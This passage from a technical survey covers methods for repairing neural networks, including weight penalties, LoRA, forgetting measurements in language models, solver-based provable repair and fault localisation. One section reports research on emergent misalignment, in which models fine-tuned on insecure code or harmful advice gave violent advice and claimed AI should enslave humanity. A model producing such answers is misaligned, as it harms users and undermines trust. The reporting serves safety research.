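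**A penalty on weight change** needs no old data in its plain form:

minimise L(failures) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

It requires a stored copy of the old weights and treats every weight as equally important. With a large λ the repair may fail, and with a small λ the penalty does little. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known importance-weighted version, multiplies each term by an importance Fᵢ:

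minimise L(failures) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ is the average squared gradient for weight i on the old task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) derive the reason for using it in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. Training ends near a minimum of the old loss, where the average gradient is close to zero, so changing the weights by Δθ raises the old loss by about ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Averages of products of gradients approximate H, and elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal entries, which are the Fᵢ values. The average gradient can be zero even when individual inputs have large gradients, so a small step may break some old inputs while helping others. Computing Fᵢ takes a pass over the old data, but the developer can then store the Fᵢ values and discard the data.

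The distance that weights move during fine-tuning predicts forgetting poorly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned small image classifiers in many ways and tested which measures predicted forgetting. The sum of absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, an importance-weighted distance explained 58%, and a measure of how much the network's outputs had changed explained 96%. Penalising weight changes can still help. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that one such penalty reduced forgetting and improved accuracy on the new task.

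**Matching the old network's outputs**, also called distillation or learning without forgetting, penalises changes in behaviour directly:

minimise L(failures) + λ · KL(new outputs ‖ old outputs)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises the new network when its outputs move away from the old network's. The penalty needs inputs but no labels, because the old network supplies the targets. It requires running both networks, and it preserves the old network's mistakes along with its correct answers, so applying it to the failures works against the repair.

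**Freezing layers** sets Δθᵢ = 0 for every weight outside the chosen layers. It needs no old data and reduces computation, particularly when only the last layer may change, which researchers have also tried on vision transformers. The frozen weights drop out of the inner product between two inputs, but the sum of the remaining terms can still be large. Gradient descent may also be unable to correct all the failures because it has fewer weights to adjust.

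**Low-rank adapters**, or LoRA, freeze a whole weight matrix W and train a small addition to it:

W_new = W + s · BA

B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and s is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter for it with r = 8 has 65,536 trainable weights. LoRA needs no old data and saves memory, and the developer can remove the repair by deleting the adapter. The rank r limits the directions in which the matrix can change but not the size of the change, so an adapter can still do a lot of damage.

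**Early stopping** ends training when accuracy on held-out inputs begins to fall. Sotoudeh and Thakur combined it with a penalty and with freezing all layers but one, and held out a quarter of the repair set to decide when to stop. On SqueezeNet the combination caused no loss of accuracy on ordinary images, but the repaired network classified at most 28% of the difficult photographs correctly. The combination did much better on ACAS Xu when it changed one of the last two layers, correcting all 5,466 unseen failures with a drawdown below 1%. To detect forgetting rather than overfitting, the held-out inputs must include examples of the old behaviour. The linear example also shows that the old behaviour can break before the repair succeeds, in which case there is no good time to stop.

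### How much language models forget

Most recent measurements of forgetting come from language models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, usually written by people or by another model. Reinforcement learning has the model generate its own answers and rewards the good ones. Both are usually used to teach a new skill, with far more data than a small repair would use, so the figures below show that forgetting can happen but don't predict how much correcting a few failures would cause.

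Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, along with mathematics and two safety tests. The example answers came from a larger model, and the reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which scores several of the model's answers to a question against one another. All figures are in percentage points:

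| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
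| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own current answers. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning had little effect in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when it used answers the model generated at the start of each pass.

Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar gap on Qwen 2.5 3B, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. They argue that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs on the new task move from the old ones. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in their language-model experiments. In the toy setting, they constructed labels that were fully correct but as close as possible to the original network's outputs, and supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than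 reinforcement learning. When a specification allows several answers, repairs can likewise aim for correct outputs close to the original ones, as BIRDNN and Veritex already do to some extent.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and the model has to generate those answers during training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5-3B's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but that the model learned a science task more slowly.

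Joshi, Srebro and Malach (November 2026) suggest in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that poor settings caused much of the reported forgetting. They reran the MMLU experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the worst case in the table, with a different learning rate and batch size. Supervised fine-tuning then matched reinforcement learning on MMLU and lost essentially nothing elsewhere. On Qwen2.5-7B, one setting scored 1.03 points lower than another on tool use but retained 9.27 points more of the model's general abilities. For chemistry, the setting with the highest gain added 2.2 points to a gain of 34.6 but raised the loss elsewhere from 1.4 to 8.5 points. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

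Careful settings did not remove the conflict on every task. On bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points when losses elsewhere were limited to 3 points. A method that trains the model on its own answers, guided by the examples, gained 18.5 points under the same limit. Training for less time would not have helped much, since severe forgetting began early. Joshi and colleagues found nothing in the training loss or the size of the weight changes that separated harmful runs from safe ones. A developer therefore has to test old abilities directly, although three well-chosen tests led to the same settings as all nine.

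Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate when training on answers from the original model. It reduced forgetting but could not match the higher gain. Shenfeld and colleagues compared dozens of settings and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning. One badly chosen learning rate therefore does not fully explain the disagreement, though supervised fine-tuning clearly need not cause as much forgetting as the table suggests. Poor results also continue to appear. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities.

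The evidence for low-rank adapters (LoRA) is similarly mixed. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small language model, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's final average accuracy was lower (59.5% against 64.5%) because the adapters also learned less. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six adapter methods and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings.

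Liu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across many learning rates, on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. On GPT-2, for every LoRA result, they found a fully fine-tuned network that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, if fine-tuning used the same optimiser as the original training. Full fine-tuning had the same advantage on Llama-2-7B. LoRA looked better only when they compared the methods at the learning rates where each learned most.

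Small reported losses also need checking. *Aletheia* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning changed the MMLU accuracy of ten models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by between −2.0 and +2.5 points. But three of them, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored only about 23% before fine-tuning. Guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%, so the test could hardly have detected forgetting in those models.

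### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on answers containing code with security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. According to Nature Asia's press summary of the study, *人工知能* ("Artificial intelligence"), it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The misaligned answers included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

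Their controls suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational material produced the effect. Later experiments produced it with other kinds of harmful data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which bad medical advice and extreme sports recommendations also produced the effect. In that work, a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, was enough.

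The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets, using LoRA. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and excluded questions from the same subject area as the training data. If a model misbehaved at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

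(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general capability, so some of its bad answers may come from lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may be partly due to its unusual architecture, much of which the adapters did not change. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

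The insecure-code data did not reproduce the original result in this study. The rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions, averaged over the eight models, was 0.00, although the broader tests found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Different models or training settings may explain the failure, but it shows that neither the dataset nor the original questions provide a reliable warning on their own.

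Several explanations are based on features the model learned before fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found patterns associated with "misaligned personas", including a toxic one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, artificially strengthened such features in previously aligned models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They linked the features to stories about villains and domination in web text. On this account, the harmful examples strengthen a general character that the model can already imitate, and that character then affects its answers on other subjects.

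This fits the first-order explanation of interference, since questions that look unrelated to a person may rely on the same features inside the network. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. None of the learning schedules they tried clearly preserved broad alignment while letting the model learn the narrow task equally well. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

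A corrective fine-tune normally trains on good answers, whereas these experiments train on bad ones. For 12 of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so there is little reason to expect a small repair with correct targets to make a model broadly malicious. The risk is greater if the targets contain flaws that the developer has missed, such as insecure code in a repair meant to improve programming. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier findings that even benign fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so a repair needs safety tests outside its own subject.

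Fine-tuning can also reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred benign examples, which had broad effects on its behaviour. But Domingues and colleagues describe other work in which common interventions produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

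## Solving for a guaranteed change to a chosen layer

Gradient descent approaches a repair in small steps and may never reach it. Another kind of fine-tuning writes the required outputs as constraints on the changes to a chosen layer's weights, then uses a solver to look for a change that satisfies all of them. If the solver finds one, the repaired network meets the specification. Otherwise, some of these methods prove that the layer has no repair of the kind they search for.

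### Why one weight has a jumpy effect

Solving for a weight change requires knowing how the output responds to it, and in a ReLU network that response can change abruptly. For inputs between 0 and 2, the toy network of Sotoudeh and Thakur described earlier computes −h₂ + h₃, where h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(wx − 1), and w is initially 1. At x = 0.75, the input to h₃ is 0.75w − 1, which stays negative until w reaches 4/3, so raising w from 1 to 4/3 does not change the output. Beyond 4/3, each increase of 0.1 in w raises the output by 0.075.

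The weight w sets both the slope of a segment and the point where the segment begins. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling. A solver that accounts for coupling must consider whether each neuron is on or off for each input in the specification. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations for a single input. Repairing even one layer is NP-hard in general.

In 2020, Goldberger, Katz and colleagues used a verification tool to search for the smallest weight change despite this difficulty. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, their method had repaired only three points on an ACAS Xu network after running for a few days. The problem is much easier for the last layer, because it usually has no activation function after it and the outputs are therefore linear in its weights.

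### Separating the two roles

PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, makes every layer as easy to repair as the final layer by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on for a given input. The second copy computes the output. If a neuron is on in the first copy, its counterpart in the second passes its input through unchanged, even if that input is negative; otherwise, the counterpart outputs zero. Before the repair, both copies have the same weights, so the pair gives exactly the same outputs as the original network.

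The repair changes one layer of the second copy. This cannot turn any neuron on or off, so the kinks in the graph stay where they were. For a fixed input x, the output is then

N′(x) = N(x) + J(x) · Δ

where Δ lists the weight changes and J(x) lists how strongly the output responds to each of them. This has the same form as the first-order approximation of fine-tuning, but here it is exact for changes of any size. It would not be exact if two layers changed at once, because their changes would multiply each other.

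The same idea works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Each neuron in the second copy uses the tangent to the curve at the value its counterpart received. PRDNN can therefore repair a finite list of points in networks with almost any activation function.

### A repair worked to the end

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, the toy network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at the first point and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from the input to the three hidden neurons, and Δ₄ the change to the constant of h₃. Only h₂ is on at 0.5, while h₂ and h₃ are both on at 1.5, so

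N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The first requirement means Δ₂ must lie between 0.6 and 1. The second means 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ must lie between 0.8 + 1.5Δ₂ and 1 + 1.5Δ₂. Finding the smallest change that satisfies such linear inequalities is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time.

The best value of Δ₂ is 0.6, because a larger one would also require larger changes to h₃. The sum 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ must then be at least 1.7. To minimise the total change, the whole correction should go into Δ₃, since one unit of Δ₃ moves the output 1.5 times as far as one unit of Δ₄. This gives Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0. The new outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, both on the edge of the permitted range.

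Minimising the largest single change instead gives Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 1.7/2.5 = 0.68. Δ₁ appears in neither requirement, so it could take any value between −0.68 and 0.68 without affecting this objective. But a non-zero value would alter the outputs for negative inputs without helping the repair.

The table compares both solutions with a third, which leaves Δ₁ at zero. The last column shows how far the output moves from its original value anywhere between x = −1 and x = 2.

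| Repair | Δ₂ | Δ₃ | Δ₄ | Total weight change | Largest weight change | Largest output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change | 0.6 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Smallest single change | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.96 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Smallest output change | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The output at 1.5 has to rise by at least 0.8, so no repair can disturb the outputs less than the one in the third row. Yet that repair has the largest total weight change of the three, and the repair with the smallest disturbs the outputs most. This is why Fu and Li object to measuring a repair by its weight change.

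All three repairs also make the network's output jump. In an ordinary ReLU network, a neuron's output starts from zero when it switches on. After the first repair in the table, h₃ switches on at x = 1 with a value of 1.13, and the network's output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47. The original network's output passes through −1 without a break. Fu and Li count this discontinuity as a defect, and in a controller it could turn a tiny change in a sensor reading into a large change in the output.

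The repaired network is no longer a standard network, because it needs two sets of weights and neurons in one copy have to control neurons in the other. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the extra computation as small and leave conversion back to a standard network for future work. Repairs to a linear last layer need no conversion, because no neurons come after it. The developer can put the new weights into the original network.

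### From points to regions

PRDNN can also repair every input in a region if the activation functions are piecewise linear. Suppose the toy network's output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original output falls from −0.5 to −1 over this interval, and its graph there consists of two straight segments that meet at x = 1. The repair keeps each segment straight, so a whole segment stays within the limits if both its ends do.

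The infinitely many inputs therefore reduce to four "key points": 0.5, 1 approached from the left, 1 approached from the right, and 1.5. The input 1 counts twice because the repaired output may jump there. At 0.5, the output −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ must be at most −0.4, so Δ₂ must be at least −0.2. At 1 from the left, the output −1 − Δ₂ must be at least −0.8, so Δ₂ must be at most −0.2. Changing this single weight by −0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7 at the four key points, which guarantees that the specification holds for the whole range.

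With more input dimensions, the segments become flat-sided shapes and the key points are their corners. Listing all the shapes is more likely to be an obstacle than running the solver. Theory suggests that the number of shapes grows roughly as mⁿ, where m is the number of neurons and n is the dimension of the region. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives about 90,000 shapes for a two-dimensional slice and 2.4 trillion for a full five-dimensional region. Sotoudeh and Thakur could list the shapes for lines through large networks and for two-dimensional slices through medium-sized ones. Their ten ACAS Xu slices produced more than 150,000 key points, and the whole repair took 21 seconds.

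Linear programs also cannot express "either of these answers", because every constraint must hold. Property φ₈ of ACAS Xu allows two advisories. At each key point, Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever of the two the original network had favoured, which is stricter than φ₈. The solver found a repair in the last layer and proved that no other layer had one, but that proof applies only to the stricter requirement.

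### Choosing the layer by trial

The developer has to choose which layer PRDNN changes, because PRDNN does not measure which layer is responsible for the failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore tried ten layers of SqueezeNet in turn for the 752 difficult photographs. PRDNN found a repair in seven layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one.

Repairing earlier layers tended to lower accuracy on ordinary images more than repairing later ones. Repairing the least harmful layer took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Sotoudeh and Thakur identified this layer using the same 500 or so images on which they report the loss, so the true loss may be slightly higher. Trying all ten layers one after another took more than four hours.

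No layer was best in every respect in their experiment on foggy digits. They repaired 100 lines, each running from a clear digit to a foggy version of it:

| Repaired layer | Gain on unseen foggy digits | Loss on clear digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second of three | 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 10 min 56 s |
| Third of three | 46.0 points | 5.9 points | 18 s |

Because PRDNN relies on trial and error, it counts as fine-tuning without fault localisation. So do methods that always repair a particular layer, such as the last one. Other methods use a solver to adjust neurons already identified as faulty, so the use of a solver does not distinguish the paradigms.

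### Keeping an ordinary network

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a second copy. Its tool, APRNN, adds constraints that keep each neuron on or off as it was for each input in the repair set. The ordinary network's outputs are then linear in the changes to one layer's weights. The constants in that layer and all later layers can change too, because they don't multiply the weight changes.

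One example network outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, while the specification requires both outputs to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Only one hidden neuron is on at these inputs. APRNN keeps it on and the others off, changes its weight from −1 to −0.4, and changes the output constant from −0.5 to −0.2. The new outputs are 0.1 and −0.1, and the network's structure is unchanged.

The extra constraints can rule out a repair that would need to turn a neuron on or off, so a solution may exist even if APRNN finds none. These constraints let APRNN run in polynomial time on a problem that is NP-hard.

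Repairing a region takes an extra step, because repairing only its corners can leave points inside it wrong. Suppose the same network must also give outputs between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. A repair that constrains only the two ends gives 0.35 and 0.4 at those ends, but 0.53 at x = 2, where the graph has a kink. APRNN first moves the kink to x = 3, at the edge of the range. The graph is then straight across the range, so a second linear program only has to repair the ends.

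APRNN removes the bends in the graph where PRDNN would add key points, so it needs only the corners of the region itself. A five-dimensional box has just 32 corners, so APRNN can handle ACAS Xu properties without cutting them into slices. But the network has to become linear across each region, which limits what it can compute there. The number of corners also doubles with each dimension, so a box of possible changes to a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

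Tao and colleagues used APRNN on large image classifiers, including ResNet152, which has 152 layers. The method requires activation functions that are linear in some parts, but they may curve elsewhere.

### Adding a patch for one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small network beside them. It finds the region around a failing input where a ReLU network is linear, then adds a correction that applies only in that region and a thin margin around it.

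Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

The output must stay between 0 and 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. All the violations lie in the region where both neurons are on, so that f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. REASSURE searches for a linear correction p(x) that brings the output at every corner of the region within the limits while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. The output at (1, 1) is 3, so the largest correction must be at least 1.

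Fu and Li print the correction −½x₁ − ½x₂, which brings the output at (1, 1) down to 2. However, it also lowers the output at another corner, (0.2, 0.4), from 0 to −0.3, which violates the specification. Subtracting a third of the region's linear function works at every corner, with the same largest correction of 1:

p(x) = −(3x₁ + x₂ − 1)/3

A second part of the patch, the support network g(x), equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within the margin. The repaired network is

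f(x) + ReLU(p(x) + g(x) − 1) − ReLU(−p(x) + g(x) − 1)

Inside the region, g is 1 and the last two terms add up to p(x). Beyond the margin, g is 0 and both terms vanish because p never exceeds 1 in size, so the original outputs there are unchanged. The margin prevents a jump like the one PRDNN introduces.

Fu and Li prove that REASSURE can always find a patch for a failing input, and that a neighbouring region still meets the specification after the repair if it did before. They report little or no change in accuracy on their benchmarks. PRDNN and APRNN offer no comparable protection for inputs outside the specification.

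The patch needs two extra neurons for every boundary of the region, plus a few more to combine them. In this example it adds 11 neurons to a network that had two. In a large network, the region may have many more boundaries. It may also contain few inputs other than the original failure, so the repair is unlikely to correct similar failures elsewhere. REASSURE also requires ReLU activations. The unlearning patches of Li and colleagues use the same construction but attach it to the fully connected layers at the end of the network, so only those layers must use ReLU.

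### The last layers of transformers

Transformers are difficult for all these methods because their inner layers contain operations that are not piecewise linear. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) therefore repairs only the last layer. Its method, PRoViT, exploits the fact that a repair set often contains only a few of the classes the network can recognise.

The last layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, turns 768 numbers into scores for 1,000 classes. A standard linear program treats all 769,000 of the layer's weights and constants as unknowns. For 700 images, it also needs about 700,000 constraints to ensure that the right class beats each of the other 999. If the images come from only 14 classes, PRoViT changes only the weights and constants for those classes, which leaves 10,766 unknowns. The scores of the other 986 classes stay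 fixed, so one constraint per image can ensure that the right class beats the highest of them. Each image needs another 13 constraints for the other classes being changed, which brings the total to about 9,800.

APRNN and Goldberger and colleagues' method both amount to the standard program when restricted to the last layer. The standard program took 28,115 seconds on these 700 images and PRoViT took 261, with similar side effects and generalisation. On larger repair sets the standard program ran out of memory, while PRoViT repaired the network on 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.12 points. PRoViT's advantage shrinks as the repair set covers more classes, and it disappears when the set covers all 1,000.

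PRoViT has two other variants. One fine-tunes the last layer by gradient descent until every image in the repair set is right. The other makes one pass of fine-tuning and then uses the linear program to correct whatever remains. Nawas and colleagues compared them on a larger transformer, ViT-L/32, using 10,000 weather-damaged images from 20 classes:

| Variant | Gain on unseen damaged images | Loss on ordinary images | Time |
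|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 31.7 points | 0.02 points | 3,095 s |
| Fine-tuning | 36.2 points | 3.24 points | 3,960 s |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | 37.8 points | 0.74 points | 3,576 s |

The result did not hold for every kind of network. When Nawas and colleagues repaired the last layer of ResNet152 on 2,000 images, the linear program lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 11.3 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 77.9. They leave the reason for the difference to future work.

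Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, changed the second-to-last layer instead of the last. They repaired two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, that had misclassified texts altered to fool them. With two classes, the last layer has only 1,536 weights, and a solver may struggle to correct many failures with so few. The layer before it has 589,824, although WARP restricts how they can change.

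An activation function follows this layer, so the outputs are not linear in its weights. PRDNN avoids this problem by using a second copy of the network. WARP instead uses the first-order approximation, solves for a small change, recalculates the approximation at the new weights and repeats. Each round solves a quadratic program, which is like a linear program but minimises the sum of squared changes. WARP stops when the actual network classifies every failure correctly by a set margin, which took four to six rounds. Brief fine-tuning may be needed before the repair to make the outputs more responsive to the layer's weights.

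The constraints also protect 200 to 800 texts that the model already classified correctly. On two tasks, both repaired models classified all the failures and all the protected texts correctly. Because WARP relies on an approximation, 16 protected texts were classified correctly but fell slightly below the guaranteed margin.

Hsu and colleagues then tested other texts that the models had classified correctly just before the repair. The break rate was 7.3% and 8.6% for recognising the sentiment of a review, and 13.8% and 16.2% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without the list of protected texts, accuracy fell almost to zero.

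The repairs helped with some unseen attacks. DistilBERT's accuracy on altered reviews rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. On the sentence task, accuracy on altered texts reached only 44.1% and 47.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

Other recent work extends the approach to new kinds of specification, such as fairness in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

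### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is most valuable for regions, which testing cannot cover. It adds less for a finite list of inputs, because running the repaired network on each one gives the same assurance. Nawas and colleagues therefore call even their gradient-descent variant provable, since it stops only when the network gets every image right, although it is not guaranteed to stop. For finite lists, the advantages of PRDNN's solver are that it finds a repair whenever the chosen layer of the decoupled network has one, and that it makes the smallest change to that layer.

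Which change is smallest depends on the layer, the architecture and the measure of size. The smallest change to the layer may not produce the smallest change in behaviour, as we saw with the toy network.

Developers can add positive inputs, which the network already handles correctly, to the specification, but the repair is then guaranteed to preserve old behaviour only on those inputs. WARP preserved every protected classification but broke as many as a sixth of the others. Each additional input also adds constraints, which leave fewer possible repairs. When Hsu and colleagues protected more texts, general accuracy improved but the repair corrected fewer unseen attacks.

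The guarantee likewise does not cover unseen failures, such as the 290 violations of φ₈ that remained after PRDNN's ACAS Xu repair. It also depends on a correct specification. If an image in the repair set is mislabelled, a successful repair ensures that the network outputs the wrong label.

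## How fault localisation selects neurons and weights

Most of the solver-based methods change a layer that the developer picks by habit or by trial. Fault localisation instead picks individual neurons or weights, usually by comparing how the network behaves on negative and positive inputs. Researchers have proposed many scores for doing this, and different scores can select different neurons or weights in the same network because they measure different things.

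### From lines of code to neurons

Fault localisation comes from software debugging, where the most studied kind, according to *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019), is spectrum-based fault localisation. A tool runs a program on a set of tests and records which lines each test executes. For each line, it counts how many failing tests and how many passing tests executed it, and how many of each did not. A formula turns these four counts into a suspicion score, which is high for a line that runs in nearly every failing test and in few passing ones. The programmer inspects the highest-scoring lines first.

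Unlike a line of code, which may not run on a given input, every neuron computes a value for every input, so each method needs its own measure of a neuron's involvement in a failure. Many neurons contribute to each output, so Eniser and colleagues look for a group of suspicious neurons and see limited value in identifying only one.

A localisation method takes a set of negative inputs and usually a set of positive ones. Some methods also compare the network with another version of itself, such as a copy saved earlier in training. The method returns a short list of neurons or weights, which an optimiser then changes. The list has to be short because most of these optimisers search by trial and error, which works poorly for adjusting every weight in a network at once.

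### Counting activations

DeepFault, the method of Eniser and colleagues, applies the software formulas almost unchanged. It treats a neuron as active on an input if its output exceeds a threshold. Let a_f and a_s be the numbers of failures and successes on which the neuron is active, and n_f and n_s the numbers on which it is inactive. DeepFault can use any of three scores:

- Tarantula = F ÷ (F + S), where F = a_f ÷ (a_f + n_f) and S = a_s ÷ (a_s + n_s)
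- Ochiai = a_f ÷ √((a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_s))
- D* = a_f³ ÷ (a_s + n_f)

All three rise when a neuron is active on more failures and fewer successes, but they can rank neurons differently. Suppose a network fails on 100 inputs and succeeds on 900:

| Neuron | Active on failures | Active on successes | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 180 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 2,560 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 10 |

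Tarantula compares only the two rates, so it ranks Q above P because Q is nine times as likely to be active on a failure as on a success. Ochiai and D* rank P higher because Q is inactive on 90 of the 100 failures and can't explain them.

The scores also disagree in real networks. In one of Eniser and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, D* placed most of the suspicious neurons in the early hidden layers, while Tarantula tended to select neurons in different layers. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Ochiai and Barinel, another score from software debugging, often select the same neurons, while Tarantula selects a different set, particularly in convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers.

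Counting activations takes one forward pass per input and needs no gradients. But the threshold discards information, since a neuron barely above it counts as much as one far above it. DeepFault also has to analyse each class separately, because images of the same class activate similar neurons. Otherwise, a neuron that detects cats would look suspicious in any network that often misclassifies cats, even if the neuron works perfectly. Eniser and colleagues use the list of suspicious neurons to generate difficult test images rather than to repair the network.

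### Comparing failures with correct behaviour

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, look for neurons that are in the wrong state for the class that the network should have predicted. They choose one layer and use decision trees to learn which neurons are typically on and which are off when the network correctly recognises each class. If several patterns fit a class, they keep the one that covers the most inputs. For a failing input x whose true class has this pattern, a neuron N is suspicious if

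- the pattern has N on, but N(x) ≤ 0, or
- the pattern has N off, but N(x) > 0.

A second score then selects among the weights that feed each suspicious neuron. If weight w connects it to a neuron with output o in the previous layer, the score is

average of |o · w| over failures − average of |o · w| over successes

NNrepair keeps the few per cent of weights with the highest scores. Because the scores use absolute values, they measure how much signal a weight carries but not whether it pushes the neuron towards the right or wrong state.

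Usman and colleagues illustrate the method with a network with two neurons in its second hidden layer. When the network correctly predicts class 0, the first neuron is off and the second is on. The input (1.5, 2) also belongs to class 0, but it turns both neurons on and the network predicts class 1. The first neuron is therefore the likely cause of the error. Changing one of its incoming weights from −1.5 to −1.9 turns it off for this input and corrects the prediction.

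The next example from Usman and colleagues shows where the method fails. The network misclassifies the input (0.6, 1), but its neurons are in the same states as for a nearby input of the same class that it classifies correctly. The pattern therefore doesn't identify a faulty neuron, and they repair the last layer instead. The method also requires enough correctly classified inputs to learn reliable patterns. They work with fully connected layers, partly because these usually have fewer neurons than other layers, which makes the patterns quicker to extract.

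BIRDNN, whose retraining method appeared earlier, also has a version with fault localisation. It compares the actual outputs of each neuron rather than its on or off state. Liang and colleagues first define a pairwise score, which takes the difference between a neuron's output on a negative input and its output on a positive one, ignores the sign, and adds up the result over all such pairs:

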